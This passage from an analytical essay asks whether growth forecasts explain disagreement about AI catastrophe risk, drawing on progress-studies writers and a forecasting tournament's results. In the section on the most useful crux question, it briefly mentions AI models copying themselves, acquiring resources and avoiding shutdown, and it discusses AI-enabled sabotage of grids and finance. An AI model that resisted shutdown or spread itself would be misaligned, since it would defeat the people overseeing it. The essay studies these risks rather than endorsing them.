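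However, the best-known progress writers don't usually defend their calm in this way. Cowen listed nine points in support of a slow take-off, and none of them is about danger. In their dialogue, Crawford and Collier cover morality, temperament, regulation and the limits of prediction, but neither gives a growth forecast or names one as the reason they disagree about AI. Cowen and Crawford might still be assuming, without saying so, that life will change slowly. But then the claim that growth forecasts explain their calm is an outsider's interpretation and needs other evidence.

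### People who break the pattern

Growth forecasts don't determine alarm, since some people expect explosive growth without fearing it. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, for example, rated such growth about as likely as not if AI learns to do most human work, and Matthew Barnett has bet on it twice. In 2025 the three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to make it possible to automate all work.

People who thought explosive growth would probably end in disaster would be unlikely to start a company to speed it up. Starting one doesn't show how likely each founder thinks a catastrophe is, and the founders may think someone else would build the technology anyway. But alarm also includes how urgently a person wants action, and trying to speed up automation is the opposite of what most alarmed people want.

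Charles Jones is an exception of the opposite kind. He expects weak links to delay AI's large gains, yet he takes catastrophe seriously enough to have studied how much governments should spend to prevent one. In most of the cases he considered in a 2025 paper, the answer was at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that would now be about $320 billion.

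| | Urges strong precautions against AI catastrophe | Plays down catastrophe or opposes slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expects explosive growth or takes it seriously | MacAskill, Davidson | Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett |
| Expects slower growth for decades | Charles Jones | Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor |

Crawford isn't in the table because he gives no growth forecast in the dialogue. Jones's placement is debatable because growth in the fast version of his model reaches double digits by 2040.

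Each of the table's four cells has someone in it, so a high growth forecast is neither necessary nor sufficient for alarm. But the table can't show how common each combination is. Most people who expect explosive growth might still be alarmed, and three founders of one company are weak evidence about the rest.

### When one broken link is enough

Jones argues that weak links may speed up AI's risks, which would explain how someone can expect slow growth and still be alarmed. Suppose a valuable service depends on ten tasks, and AI has an even chance of mastering each one by some date, independently of the others. The chance that it can do all ten, and so provide the whole service, is about 0.1%, while the chance that it can do at least one is about 99.9%. If an attacker can stop the service by disrupting any one of the tasks, harmful uses may arrive long before the large gains.

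In the June 2026 interview *Our AI Future From Abundance to Apocalypse*, Jones says "we definitely have to worry about" attacks on the electric grid and the financial system. He expects a very bright future if the world gets through that period. This is compatible with the more hopeful summary of his talk with Tonetti. Slow growth could leave decades to prepare for AI that outperforms people at everything, but little time to protect a power grid from criminals using AI that is already good at programming.

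The argument is stronger for sabotage than for extinction. Someone can cause a blackout by disabling part of a grid, but killing everyone would take many steps, and people would try to stop it. An AI that needed factories, robots and supplies to carry out such a plan would face some of the same bottlenecks as a company building houses. The argument also leaves out defence. A bank can use AI to find the flaws in its own software, though it has to fix nearly all of them because an attacker needs only one.

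A person's fear therefore depends partly on whether they think AI must succeed at a long series of steps to cause a catastrophe, or people must succeed at a long series of steps to survive. Bottlenecks make people safer in the first case, but in the second a single human failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Twenty-two people try to find out why they disagree

The most direct test of the growth explanation is the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person follow-up to its 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023, people who strongly disagreed about AI risk tried to work out why they disagreed.

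The 11 "concerned" participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) were AI safety researchers and other specialists, whom the institute found largely through staff at Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were subject experts.

The institute asked each participant for roughly 24 to 80 hours over eight weeks, and they spent 25 to 100. The median was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky, which argues that AI could automate research and make this the most important century in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

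They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall among the concerned. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously. Both groups could explain the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

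The forecasters also disagreed widely about growth. They estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the chance of a catastrophe if it did.

| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if that happens | 26% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 19.75% | 0.1% |

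The lowest growth forecast among the concerned was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%, so the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. This is the best evidence that people who expect faster growth are also more concerned about AI, although the institute chose participants for their extreme views on risk, which makes the connection look stronger than it would in a random group.

Agreeing about growth would barely have reduced the two groups' disagreement about risk. The medians in the table imply an overall risk of about 22.4% for the concerned and 0.11% for the sceptics. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's growth forecast and changed nothing else, their figure would rise to 0.27%. If the concerned adopted the sceptics' growth forecast, their figure would fall to 19.9%. In either case, at least 89% of the original gap of about 22.3 percentage points would remain.

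Growth forecasts appear to explain more of the difference in alarm when the two groups' risk estimates are compared as ratios. The concerned group's median estimate is about 200 times the sceptics', but would be only about 80 times as high if the sceptics accepted the concerned group's growth forecast. Such calculations are rough because each median may come from a different person, and the researchers inferred the last row of the table from the participants' other answers.

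The participants disagreed on whether explosive growth would be a bad sign. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely and four saw no effect. Six of the 11 concerned participants would be less worried if it happened. One said that growth that fast would mean people had found a way to control very capable AI. Another reasoned that if humanity had survived a year of such growth, it had already survived AI able to cause it.

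Most participants seem to have treated growth as a sign of what kind of world they were in, so their answers are weaker evidence about whether growth itself causes danger. Someone who sees the economy booming learns that AI is powerful, but also that it hasn't yet caused a disaster. The second fact can outweigh the first even if making AI more powerful does raise the risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about milder growth, specifically whether American growth would average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030. For the median person in each group, learning the answer wouldn't change their estimate of AI risk at all. Many didn't regard growth as closely related to that risk, or thought that 4% wouldn't be very surprising.

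### The question that would help most

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 questions whose answers, by 2030, might bring the two sides closer together, and tested the most promising. The best was whether an organisation such as METR would conclude by then that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%.

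Learning the answer to even this question should reduce the expected difference between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Much of that reduction comes from the possibility that no such model appears, which would make the concerned person slightly less worried. If one did appear, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%.

The groups agreed much more about AI's abilities than about growth or risk. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the sceptics expected important tasks to remain, robots to take longer and people to hold back some powerful systems. They put the chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely used at 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The sceptics' reasons are the main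 arguments for gradual diffusion, and most of the sceptics had no connection with the progress movement.

The two groups' expectations about the pace of change may explain more of the difference in alarm than their growth forecasts do. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of disasters from AI, including the loss of half the population or a steep fall in well-being.

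| Chance of a severe bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 points |
| Within about 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

Allowing more time removes nearly two thirds of this gap. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. So a belief in slow change seems to explain a good part of the sceptics' calm about this century, at least for the wider set of disasters. But a forecast of GDP growth is only one sign of how fast someone expects the world to change, and a fairly poor one if the dangerous changes happen inside AI companies or armies.

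The experiment can't show that the same is true of the progress movement. Nothing suggests that the nine superforecasters who took part cared especially about zoning or science funding. The experiment also took place just after GPT-4's release, so it is weak evidence of how either side would interpret the AI of late 2026.

### Other explanations

Growth forecasts leave so much of the gap in alarm unexplained that other differences must matter. Alarm includes both an estimate of how likely harm is and a call for action, and some differences could affect only one of these.

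How much moral weight people give future generations mostly affects their calls for action. In the discussion following *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, Daniel (2021) gives the example of an economy growing at 3% a year, which after 500 years becomes more than a hundred times as large as one growing at 2%. Faster growth is therefore extremely valuable if civilisation lasts a few centuries. If it lasts billions of years, physical limits will end exponential growth early, and a small change in the chance of survival matters far more. One commenter reported that Cowen expects advanced civilisation to last only another 600 or 700 years, and therefore sees less reason to play safe on every decision. Crawford hopes it will last millions of years but cares more about people who already exist, and calls himself an enlightened egoist. However, Collier isn't a longtermist and still worries about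 AI. An event that might kill everyone alive is alarming even to someone who gives no weight to later generations, as Jones's spending estimate shows.

Fear of stagnation makes anything that slows technology look more dangerous. Crawford thinks that effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable, whereas his own movement sees it as fragile. For most of history, inventive periods were short. He cites a San Francisco crowd that had recently set fire to a self-driving car as a sign that the public may not want progress to continue. This fear explains well why he resists new agencies, but it fits Cowen's recent views on AI less well, since Cowen now says that not much could slow AI. The fear also overlaps with the growth forecast, because someone who fears that growth will fade is unlikely to expect it to explode.

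Trust in adaptation affects the probability directly. Crawford wrote in 2021 that he wasn't convinced slowing down would reduce even existential risks, because more knowledge, technology and wealth might be the best protection. In the 2024 dialogue he points to Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers tested electrical parts and building materials a century ago and helped make fires much rarer. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment similarly expected people to respond well to early signs of danger. This explanation has unusually direct support, because people changed their minds when they saw evidence of a response. One concerned participant halved an estimate of 60%, partly because the public and leading figures had begun to take the risk seriously. But people can study fires one building at a time, while a first failure with a superhuman AI might leave no chance to learn from it.

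Distrust of regulation explains the policy disagreement better than it explains the difference in probabilities. Crawford fears that agencies will demand proof of safety and halt progress. Collier agrees that regulators seriously harmed nuclear power but thinks competent ones have been good for aviation. Distrust could also lower someone's estimate of the danger, because a person who expects a warning about AI to lead to bad laws has a motive to doubt the warning. But some sceptics in the 2023 experiment were calm because they expected effective guardrails, and one complained that AI experts underestimated how extensive these would be.

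Group loyalty is harder to separate from ordinary trust. Participants on each side of the experiment would revise their estimates most if people like themselves changed their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's figure would fall from about 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't move. Sceptics would instead raise theirs to 1% if the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. This may be sensible, since a respected colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that AI safety researchers have more to lose by being wrong, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. Loyalty also has limits as an explanation,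 because Mechanize founders Besiroglu and Erdil had worked for years at a research group with funding from Open Philanthropy without becoming similarly alarmed.

People also differ in how far they trust long theoretical arguments. Crawford thinks effective altruists are more willing to accept a model's conclusion when it contradicts intuition or goes far beyond the data. Rosenberg and colleagues found much the same division, although their sceptics came from a different community. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they worried about it. The concerned group's starting point was that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

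A willingness to trust theory over the historical record could lead people to expect both explosive growth and catastrophe. Expecting explosive growth requires trusting a theory about automation over 150 years of American growth at about 2% a year, and expecting catastrophe requires trusting a theory about AI's future goals over a record in which no technology has killed everyone. People who accept the first kind of argument will often accept the second, so growth forecasts and alarm would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Clancy's doubts about explosive growth come partly from a suspicion of reasoning without data.

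Cowen doesn't quite fit, because he criticises AI worriers for having too little formal theory. The founders of Mechanize don't quite fit either, because they trust models of growth but apparently not the arguments for catastrophe. This also may not be a general difference in how people think, because anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to rely on theory.

### Why the gap became more visible after 2022

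The two sides already disagreed about growth before ChatGPT, and the alarm about AI also predates it. When Daniel compared the movements in 2021, he listed AI among the catastrophes that worried longtermists most, and noted that they expected AI to speed up progress anyway. Cowen's growth forecast stayed almost the same from 2023 to 2026. Since the disagreement about growth hardly changed, it can't by itself explain why the argument became so much louder.

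The decisions people faced did change. In 2021 the two movements mostly argued about which research deserved money, and a donor could support both. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, governments began to consider rules for AI, and some people called for a pause. Crawford said in 2024 that the wish to steer technology easily turns into general calls to slow or halt it, and he thought this was happening with AI. People who had accepted their disagreement about the distant future now had to take sides on laws that would affect the next few years.

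If growth forecasts alone determined who wanted a pause, the two movements would swap positions, because people who expect explosive growth also expect to lose far more output from a year's delay. Those who expect such growth and still want a pause must think the delay would prevent enough harm to justify the lost output.
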